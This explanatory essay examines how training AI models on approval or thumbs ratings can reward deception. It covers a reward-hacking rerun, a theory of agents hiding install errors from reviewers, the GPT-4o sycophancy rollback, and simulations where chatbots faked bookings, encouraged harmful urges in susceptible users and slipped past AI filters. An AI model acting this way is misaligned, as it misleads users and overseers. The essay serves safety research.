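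Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model in training and the reward model. This required a model that could handle longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with the newer and slightly larger Llama 3.1. They also wrote new prompts, which required the model to reason before answering and described a checker that marks whether each quotation appears in the story.

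With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. (The appendix to the critique gives 36% and 70% for the start and end of the training curve.) There was no sign of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure.

### How much the rerun settles

Chandna and colleagues had made several changes at once, so they ran another test with the new model and prompts. This time they withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it again for the model in training. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text seems to explain why the original training did not make the model more accurate.

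Chandna and colleagues' summary attributes the reward hacking in the original simulation entirely to the missing story text, but their own test contradicts that. They counted reward hacking as reward going up while accuracy goes down, and this pattern was absent even when they withheld the story. Either the new model or the new prompts were enough to remove it, and they did not find out which. They argue that the original finding is fragile in either case, since a newer model or a modest increase in realism makes it disappear. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is narrower than the claim in their summary.

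Their larger omission was not repeating the human study. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that people accepted more of the wrong answers, and a rise in accuracy can't show whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. If false approval in the rerun had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did originally, reviewers would have accepted a wrong answer in 24% of all cases at the start, when 51% of answers were wrong, and in 20% at the end, when 28% were wrong. People would have been misled less often overall, even though the remaining mistakes had become much harder to catch.

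Chandna and colleagues argue that fooling the reward model is an important precondition for fooling people, so their result makes the finding about people less likely to hold. This is plausible for the reading task, where invented quotations accounted for much of the effect. They did not rerun the other reading setting, but its reward model was also trained without access to the stories, and they see no reason why it would not have the same problem.

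The programming result is more credible. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and its 384-token limit on solutions could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But most descriptions were complete, and the model could solve around 35% of the problems at the start. Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults accounted for most of the effect. They did not retrain the programming model. They had a small academic budget, and each of their reading runs had occupied eight high-end graphics processors for about three days.

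### Is a judge without the story realistic?

Wen and colleagues answered the criticism in a statement published with it. They wrote that they had deliberately built flaws into the rewards to study what happens under flawed supervision. They said they had never prompted the model to deceive people, given it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving anyone. They also argued that misleading the evaluators was an unintended side effect, since the evaluators differed considerably from the reward models.

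That is a fair defence against the charge that they had, in effect, trained models to deceive. It matters less to anyone who wants to know what ordinary training does, because a set-up can make honest success nearly impossible even if nobody intended deception.

The reward model was not given the story because real reviewers with limited time cannot read a long document to check every answer, and earlier experiments on supervision had withheld the text from judges for similar reasons. On whether this was realistic, Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in the earlier experiments this setup imitated had help, such as verified quotations or an opponent who argued for the other answer. Wen and colleagues' own evaluators also had an advantage over the reward model, because they had three minutes with the story, which is long enough to look up a quotation.

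On the shortened stories, Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that companies without the computing power of the largest laboratories may have to accept this. Some developers probably do make this mistake. But reviewers' limited time doesn't justify withholding the full story from the model that has to answer the question. A developer who looked at the outputs might also well notice that nearly every answer was B.

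According to Chandna and colleagues, the original paper mentioned neither restriction. Its abstract in the conference record describes the method as "a standard RLHF pipeline". Readers therefore had good reason to think the figures reflected normal practice. In their reply, Wen and colleagues instead call the work a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers give a particular fault in order to study it. Under that description, the experiment is still useful but supports a different claim.

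### Why a judge who lacks the facts rewards appearances

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the idea that training exploits what reviewers can't see. The proof applies to reviewers who reason sensibly but see only part of what happened, and it does not depend on this experiment.

In one of their examples, an AI agent has to set up a graphics card by installing the drivers and then CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on the card. The reviewer sees only a log of messages. If the agent installs CUDA normally, the log records either a success or an error. The agent can also add a short command that discards error messages, so that the log still shows a success but not a failure. If the agent stops after the drivers, the log contains nothing about CUDA either.

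Suppose installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses 5 more. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it stopped after installing the drivers. The reviewer therefore gives the log an expected score of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1.

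| What happened | True value | Value to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −9 | −1 |
| Agent stopped after the drivers | 1 | −1 |

If the installation works half the time, installing normally is worth 3.5 points on average, and the reviewer values it at 3.5 too. Installing with errors hidden is worth only 1 point, but the reviewer values it at 5. Training on this reviewer's choices will teach the agent to hide its errors.

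This happens even though the reviewer is somewhat suspicious. As with the robot hand, adding more reviewers would not help. With these values, the agent benefits from hiding errors whenever the reviewer's suspicion is below 50%. More generally, if hiding a failure loses r points, the threshold is 5 / (5 + r). Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents with different values and found that the behaviour switched at exactly the threshold the formula gives.

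A more suspicious reviewer creates a different problem. Suppose the reviewer thinks a silent log means a hidden failure 80% of the time, and the installation works only one time in five. The best decision is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point, whereas trying to install CUDA is worth −1 on average. But stopping produces a silent log, which this reviewer values at −7. Training now favours a normal installation that will probably fail, because it proves that the agent has hidden nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

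Their theorem states that these are the only two ways to go wrong in such a setting. For any policy, on average:

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

Here overestimation and underestimation are the average amounts by which the reviewer rates outcomes too highly and too low. If neither the truly best policy nor the one that looks best to the reviewer is best by both standards, the one that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the other. The left-hand side is therefore larger for it, and so is the right-hand side, which means more overestimation, less underestimation or both. When overestimation rises along with apparent value, Lang and colleagues call the result deceptive inflation, even if the agent does not intend to deceive.

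The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that the reviewer's beliefs stay fixed. If the reviewer knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, the average apparent value would equal the true value and the problem would disappear. But training changes the agent's behaviour, so a reviewer whose suspicions were accurate at the start may be too trusting later.

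A developer could try to correct for what the reviewer cannot see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed to choose the best policy. When the training took account of the reviewer's exact beliefs, it found the best policy in three cases, once by luck. However, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so a developer cannot learn from any number of comparisons that the reviewer would value the two differently. The correction also requires knowing exactly what a reviewer believes on seeing each log, which no developer knows for real people.

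### When convincing mistakes are likely to appear

In a blog post about the paper, Lang connects this theory to Wen and colleagues' experiment. If every output is either right or wrong and the reviewer either approves or rejects it, the equation becomes:

approval rate − accuracy = share wrong but approved − share right but rejected

Whenever training on approval raises approval but leaves accuracy the same, reviewers must be accepting more wrong answers, rejecting fewer right ones, or both. Rejecting fewer right answers would be welcome, since it would mean the model had learned to explain itself better. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the rise in approval came mostly from evaluators accepting more wrong answers.

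Lang also distinguishes between reviewers who lack information, time or expertise, and his theory covers only the first group. It fits the reward model that never received the story, but it fits the human evaluators less well because they had the story and lacked the time to read it properly. It is still an open question how far the mathematics applies to people in a hurry, though having no time to read a text is not so different from not having the text.

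The theory, the control and the rerun suggest that training will make mistakes more convincing under two conditions. The reward must sometimes fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and becoming more accurate must be harder for the model than becoming more persuasive. Both conditions held for most of the reading questions in the original experiment. When the model and its judge had the full text, training made the model more accurate. Even under the original restrictions, the effect may depend on the model, since Llama 3.1 did not lose accuracy when the story was missing.

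The rises of 18 to 24 points are therefore poor estimates of what happens in ordinary training, where developers try to give a model enough information to do the task. A better estimate would require repeating the human study with models from a corrected set-up, which neither team has done. Chandna and colleagues consider it clearly true in theory that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say that this has already happened in commercial systems, where the feedback came from users rather than paid raters.

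## Training on users' thumbs: the GPT-4o rollback and a simulated test

The best-documented commercial case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and withdrew it within days. The company published a short explanation on April 29 and a fuller one on May 2 that described how it trains its models and decides whether to release them.

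### What the update did

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

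Much of the behaviour was merely embarrassing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025). Willison (2025) highlighted a case in which ChatGPT praised a user's absurd business idea as genius and advised investing $30,000 in it.

Other cases were more serious. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, describes a case reported by Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the model also endorsed delusional statements. OpenAI itself said the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

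These are individual cases, and OpenAI gave no figure in either explanation for how much more sycophantic the model had become.

### How thumbs became part of the reward

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. For each one, staff tested many small changes separately and then combined them. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weights on these signals determine what the model learns.

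The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings. Such a model would learn from single answers, whereas an ordinary reward model learns from pairs of answers. OpenAI considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, and Lambert has long wondered which users regularly click it.

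OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". To see how this could happen, take an invented example in which the existing signals score a flattering answer 0.3 points below a frank one, so training discourages flattery. A new thumbs signal, after weighting, scores the flattering answer 0.15 points higher than the frank one. The flattering answer is still 0.15 points behind overall, so a test of this change alone would find nothing alarming. If two other changes each add 0.15 points, the flattering answer ends up 0.15 points ahead, and training starts to encourage flattery.

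This fits OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial by itself. Two of the other changes involved fresher data and ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about a user from earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Lambert suspects that the thumbs signal was also easy to over-optimise. He argues that when a model is trained on several rewards, reinforcement learning always improves on the simplest one. "Always" is too strong, but a warmer tone is probably easier to learn than better judgement, so a signal that responds to tone could have more influence than its weight suggests. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. Shapira and colleagues make a similar conjecture.

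OpenAI's explanation is untested. The company called it an "early assessment", and wrote that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The rollback removed every change at once, so the model's recovery does not show which ones mattered. To find out, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and it reported no such comparison.

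It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described them as one way it teaches models to apply its principles, and blamed the update's problems on too much attention to short-term feedback. The update may have added a separate reward for thumbs ratings or just given them more weight.

Some well-respected people in the field believed that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and retreated only because of the reaction. Lambert disagrees and attributes the episode to errors in training and evaluation. People who train model behaviour at several laboratories had told him that they were not thinking about keeping users engaged at all. His sources may not know what their managers want, but the mechanism does not require such an intention, since a developer who sincerely wants to give people answers they find useful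 could add the same reward.

### Why the release review let it through

Before a release, OpenAI ran four kinds of checks. Offline evaluations scored the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users and severe harms. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company called "vibe checks". In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how much they used the model.

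The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against good scores. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

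OpenAI should have given less weight to the good thumbs ratings in the A/B test. The model had just trained on ratings of the same kind, so it was likely to do well on them whether or not its answers had improved. Relying on those ratings was like checking the simulated robot hand's grasp by watching more clips from the same camera.

Lambert is somewhat sympathetic to the decision. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and notes that models often feel odd in ways that are hard to identify. For example, many programmers thought Claude 3.7 was worse than its predecessor, although the problems were minor. If a developer blocked every release that made a tester uneasy, it would release very little.

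But OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against numbers partly because it had not measured sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers were also working on related problems, such as emotional reliance and models mirroring users. None of this work had produced a sycophancy test for the release process.

The same population that liked the model in testing complained about it after release. OpenAI did not explain the difference. One likely reason is that users rate a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and compliments that please them at first may become tiresome within days. A small A/B test may also have included too few of the conversations where flattery does the most harm. Lambert suggests the new version may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal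 reflection and debate. If so, a favourable average would have been accurate but would have hidden those failures. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made personal advice a primary focus, although people were using ChatGPT for it much more than a year earlier.

### What developers promised and what they now test

OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good and the only evidence against the model was qualitative. It also said it would give testers' impressions more weight, add sycophancy tests to the release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It had said little about the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be small, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

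OpenAI's first explanation of the rollback included a plan to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That would help with flattery that users soon find annoying, but it would do less for users who stay happy with bad advice, such as someone who never learns that they had the weaker case in a quarrel.

The next major model, GPT-5, scored better on sycophancy than GPT-4o. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the version that reasons before it answers (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward while training GPT-5, so some improvement in the offline scores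 was to be expected. The A/B figures are more persuasive because they come from real conversations, and they provide the kind of information the April tests lacked.

Later tests focus more on situations where flattery is dangerous. In October 2025, OpenAI added test sets for mental health and for emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and reacts to what it writes. These tests are closer to real use than fixed prompts, because some faults emerge only after many exchanges. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It also made fewer factual errors in conversations where users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model, which is a more informative use of user feedback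 than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The metric in the simulated conversations is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies. It can miss sycophancy, because a reply can flatter someone into a poor decision without violating any policy. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that when OpenAI ran such tests on an earlier model, they checked only for policy violations.

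*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a broader test of compliance with the whole Model Spec, using 596 prompts, including some on honesty and personality. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The prompts cover 225 points in the Spec, with fewer than three prompts per point on average, so the test is poor at detecting a change in one trait. They are also simple, everyday requests. Guo and Wolfe caution that some improvement is to be expected because the Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models. GPT-5 Thinking, the highest-scoring model, was also the grader. People checked the grading criteria against sample answers, but the model could still have favoured its own responses.

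Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but it had a reservation about what it called "wet blanket" responses. A test that counts only agreement would miss this opposite fault, or even score it as an improvement.

Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, described an automated audit of the model's behaviour. Anthropic avoided the overlap that weakened OpenAI's A/B test by building its alignment tests, except where it noted otherwise, with different tools, prompts and detailed scenarios from those it uses in training. It acknowledged thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together. Anthropic also found the model less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. The model more often followed a developer's instructions to assert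 something false when it judged the harm to be low.

Comparing companies on these tests is hard. As Mowshowitz points out in *GPT-5.6*, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly run their detailed tests on their own models, so a reader often can't tell whether a score is good.

### A simulated version of the same training

The year before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They expected developers to want such training because the ratings are free, plentiful and specific to each user. Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training.

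The researchers trained the model in rounds. In each round, it held many conversations with a second language model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Each reply's score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the simulated user gave to each, so a reply equally likely to get an 8 or a 9 scored 8.5. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.

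Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) then made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely. KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it needs only single replies marked good or bad, not two replies to the same prompt. The updated model was then used in a new round of conversations, and the process repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

The experiment covered four settings, with about 128,000 opening scenarios in all.

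| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To report success, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking | To leave out the risks and recommend it |
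| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the model behaved acceptably in nearly all cases, except for some of the action advice and a fair amount of political agreement. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued, even though KTO supplied no examples of manipulation for the model to copy. KTO could only reinforce what the model wrote, so each round must have started from small variations in fairly harmless replies. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in three sizes of Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and in early experiments with a different training method.

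In one booking scenario, a user wants three tickets to *Hamilton* for their parents' anniversary. The assistant calls the booking tool, which returns a database error that the user cannot see. If the assistant mentions the error, the simulated user tends to give a low rating. After training, the assistant often told the user that the booking had succeeded. At other times it asked for more details as though nothing had gone wrong, or suggested that the trip might not be a good idea.

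A user who believes the tickets are on their way has good reason to click thumbs up, and will learn the truth only at the theatre. Lang and colleagues' example of hidden installation errors works the same way.

But in this setting, as in the shortened reading task that Wen and colleagues used, the model could raise its score by misleading people and had almost no way to raise it by doing the job. The tool failed every time, so no honest reply could end in a booking. The error message also included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error, which discouraged the model from offering another try. A more realistic tool would work most of the time, and training would then also reward the model for using it properly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the constant failures are unrealistic. They wanted to show that deception can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate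 how often it would.

### Two users in a hundred

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That assumption may be reasonable for a hidden booking error, but most people with a gambling problem probably wouldn't approve of a therapist who told them to keep gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into a group that rewarded encouragement of harmful urges and a group that rewarded good advice. Notes at the start of each conversation, like those ChatGPT's memory might supply, described users in the first group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and those in the second as independent.

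Even when only 2% of users were in the susceptible group, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would disappear with an even smaller group.

Hypothetical ratings show why such a small group matters. Suppose a susceptible user rates harmful encouragement 9 and good advice 4, while other users rate them 2 and 8.

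| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 8.02 |

A model that cannot tell the two groups apart earns its highest rating by giving everyone good advice. Once it can tell them apart, it can raise that rating by treating them differently, but only by a tenth of a point. A developer who watched average satisfaction would barely notice the change.

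Describing users as gullible in the notes may have made it obvious whom to manipulate, so the researchers tried several alternatives, with equal numbers of susceptible and other users. In one, the only difference between the groups was a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to use that cue even faster. In another, the model had no notes and the opening messages were identical for both groups, so it could learn about the user only from the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users. Without an explicit cue, the model targeted users less accurately but still caused harm, including to some people who would have preferred good advice.

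Paid raters offer some protection here because a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer. It can learn what pleases raters in general but cannot adapt to one person's weakness. Williams and colleagues point out that this protection disappears when raters write their own prompts, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

The GPT-4o update flattered people so widely that complaints exposed the problem within days. A model that misbehaved with only one user in fifty would be harder to catch through complaints, because the people it encouraged would be the most likely to approve.

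### Why standard sycophancy tests missed it

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models with two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a standard test of toxic language. In one sycophancy test, the user suggests an answer to a quiz question; in the other, the user asks for feedback on a piece of work. Training often made no difference to the scores, even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful behaviour. The therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model.

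The standard tests missed the harmful behaviour partly because it depended on a cue. Nothing in a quiz question suggests that the user is dependent on the chatbot, so the model answers as it would answer anyone. The tests also didn't include the kinds of situations where the behaviour appeared. An assistant can answer geography questions accurately and still report a booking it never made. The behaviour did extend beyond the exact situations used in training, since a model trained only on action advice also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

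OpenAI's newer tests come closer. In one test of GPT-6 Astra, the model receives a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test counts how often the final answer fails to admit this. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning setting. Conversations with simulated users could also reveal targeting if some of those users have the weaknesses a model might have learned to exploit. Williams and colleagues recommend checking outputs on the kinds of prompts used in training, which only the developer can do.

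The researchers tried an ordinary precaution, mixing safety data into the training, including the HH-RLHF ratings from Anthropic's crowdworkers. Even when such data made up as much as 75% of the total, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the precaution had worked.

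### What happened when AI judges filtered the data

An outsider should often be able to tell when a user has given a thumbs-up to something harmful. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini review the conversations and remove the bad ones before each round of training. They tried four versions of this filter. In the simplest, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the assistant's behaviour was harmful, and in another it was also given written principles for deciding. A third version rated harm from 1 to 5 and discarded anything above 2. The last kept the rejected conversations and used them as examples of what to avoid.

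Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Although the judge could see the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception, it let through many of these conversations, in which questions like the one about the weather looked like ordinary helpfulness.

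This is arguably worse than the original problem. A traveller with no ticket eventually finds out, but someone who decides to stay home because of the weather may never learn that the booking tool was broken.

The filter failed differently in the therapy and political settings. The judge recognised and removed most of the harmful conversations, leaving only borderline cases, but the model still learned from those to produce plainly harmful replies. Presumably, mild encouragement passed the filter and earned high ratings, and the model extended the pattern to replies more harmful than any that had passed. Discarding the worst replies removes the reward for them but does not penalise them. The fourth version of the filter added a penalty, but was not consistently better.

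The researchers asked a trained therapy model to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done during training. The reasoning almost never led to better advice. In one case, the model wrote that a recovering methamphetamine user needed a small dose to keep his job, and that recommending one would help him. The researchers call this motivated reasoning induced by reinforcement learning. They had to prompt the model very forcefully to explain its motives, so the explanations may not reflect what produced the replies. But a monitor that checked only for stated ill intent would have missed most of these cases, because the reasoning nearly always justified the advice as good for the user.

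### Simulated users and real ones

The experiment's main weakness is that no person rated anything. Llama 3 8B played the user in three settings and GPT-4o-mini in the fourth, and the researchers' prompts determined what these simulated users would like. The experiment therefore shows what training does if some people reward harmful encouragement, but it can't show that they do, because the researchers assumed it. The action-advice setting relied on an especially generous assumption that people who took the harmful step would then have a good experience and rate the chatbot more highly.

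Williams and colleagues reply that the assumption has to hold for only a small minority. In April 2025, 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users would have been 10 million people. In experiments, real participants also rated answers higher when the answers took their side, though they were mostly judging advice about everyday conflicts, not addiction or violence.

The 2% result is also less secure because the simulated users rated every conversation, and did so fairly consistently. Real people click a thumb only occasionally and for many reasons, and a susceptible person may well give good advice a thumbs-up on a better day. This noise would blur the difference between the two groups and slow the learning, although a company with millions of ratings could still detect a faint pattern. The researchers did not test how much noise would eliminate the effect.

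They also cite Wen and colleagues' study as evidence that real people respond in a similar way. That support is weaker than it seemed in 2024, because Chandna and colleagues later found faults in the reading task. Williams and colleagues add that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is suggestive, but those platforms differ from others in many ways, including the kind of relationship they invite users to form with a chatbot.

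Running this experiment on real users would mean repeatedly deploying a model that might learn to harm them, which is expensive and hard to justify ethically. The GPT-4o update is the nearest thing to such a test. Unlike the simulation, it involved thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real people, a commercial model and a review that could have stopped the release. But it has no comparison group, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the flattery was caused by the ratings. Williams and colleagues controlled the feedback and could follow its effects round by round, but their users were simulated.

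## Repeated rounds: when model and reviewer change each other

Developers usually release a chatbot, collect people's reactions to it and train the next version partly on those reactions. Williams and colleagues simulated several rounds of this cycle, but their simulated users' tastes stayed the same. Real reviewers' tastes can change, and the model may be one cause.

Three separate feedback loops can operate over repeated rounds. A developer can retrain a model on outputs that people approved. People's judgement can shift as they use the model. Within a single conversation, the model's agreement can strengthen a user's belief, which then prompts more agreement, without any retraining.

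### Retraining on the outputs people pick

The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt and lets the user enlarge a favourite. Many of these enlarged pictures ended up in JourneyDB, a public dataset that developers can use to train other models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when many generations of models are trained on pictures that users chose from earlier models' output.

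In Ferbach and colleagues' mathematical model, the current system produces K outputs and a person picks one. The chance of picking an output is proportional to e^reward, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. The next system learns only by imitating the picked outputs, without using rewards or rejected outputs. They prove that this imitation alone raises the average reward every round, and that in the end only the highest-rewarded outputs that the first system could produce are left.

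This happens because when people pick an output unusually often, it takes up a larger share of the next training set. When K is very large, each round changes the probabilities exactly as one round of preference training does at an optimisation pressure of β = 1. In this simple case, the effects multiply, so t rounds are equivalent to one round of preference training at β = t. A developer can therefore end up with a model far from the original even if each version stays close to the last.

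The proof assumes that people's tastes never change, that rewards have an upper limit, that each system imitates its data perfectly, and that the first system already produces some of the best outputs. It does not assume that people reward quality, so if they reward agreement, the system converges on agreement.

The preference can be unintentional. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image model on its own pictures of ten kinds of object, keeping those that a classifier was most confident about, regardless of which kind they showed. Some kinds were easier to classify confidently, so the mix of pictures grew more uneven with each round. A general preference for clear answers might favour false ones in the same way if they were easier to state clearly.

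Mixing in fresh real data, such as photographs or text that people produced, limits the drift. The average reward still rises, but Ferbach and colleagues prove that the system stays within a fixed distance of the real data if picked outputs make up a small enough share of each training set (less than a quarter when the choice is among four pictures). In their experiment, the mix stayed roughly even when that share was one-third. But in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from people who picked outputs maliciously.

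### A 60% preference over five rounds

A modest bias can build up quickly over repeated rounds. In the Great Wall example, endorsement starts at 30% and raters prefer the endorsing answer in 60% of mixed pairs. If the developer trains at β = 1 and begins each round from the previous round's model, every round multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5.

Now suppose someone looks up the facts for one mixed pair in six and labels it correctly. The endorsing answer loses those pairs and still wins 60% of the rest, so it wins 5/6 × 60% = 50% overall. At 50%, the reward gap is zero and the drift stops.

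| Round | No pairs checked | One in six checked | One in three checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39.1% | 30% | 22.2% |
| 2 | 49.1% | 30% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 59.1% | 30% | 11.3% |
| 4 | 68.5% | 30% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 76.5% | 30% | 5.3% |

Without checks, five rounds at β = 1 lead to the same 76.5% endorsement as one round at β = 5. Endorsement would grow more slowly if the developer instead retrained the model on the answers people picked from pairs, as in Ferbach and colleagues' set-up with K = 2. The odds would rise about 1.2-fold each round, and endorsement would reach 53% after five.

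Checking one pair in six keeps endorsement at its current level. If the checks began after the third round, endorsement would stay at 59.1%, and the developer would have to check more pairs to lower it. A stronger bias also requires more checks. If the endorsing answer won 80% of mixed pairs, the developer would have to check three in eight just to stop the drift.

The calculation assumes that the checked pairs are like the rest. Suppose staff check only easy pairs, in which raters would have chosen the endorsing answer just 10% of the time. The overall rate then falls only from 60% to 58.3%, and the odds of endorsement are still multiplied by 1.4 each round. If staff instead check pairs in which the endorsing answer would have won 90% of the time, the rate falls to 45% and endorsement declines.

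The bias also has to stay constant. If raters' preference for the endorsing answer rose from 60% to 65%, that answer would still win 54% of the time with one pair in six checked, and endorsement would start to increase again. Using the model might cause such a rise.

### People who pick up the machine's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people learn a bias from an AI system that learned it from other people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants said "more sad" 53% of the time.

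The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers, and it labeled 65% of new groups "more sad". When they trained the same classifier on the correct answers instead, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias.

The amplification came from noise in the labels. Participants were right only 63% of the time, and a program trained to match unreliable labels can do well by guessing the more common label when the picture doesn't help. To test this, Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", and it called every group sad. When they trained it on correct labels with 3% switched, the bias stayed at 3%. Random errors mostly cancel out in a tally of votes, but here they made a small shared error much larger.

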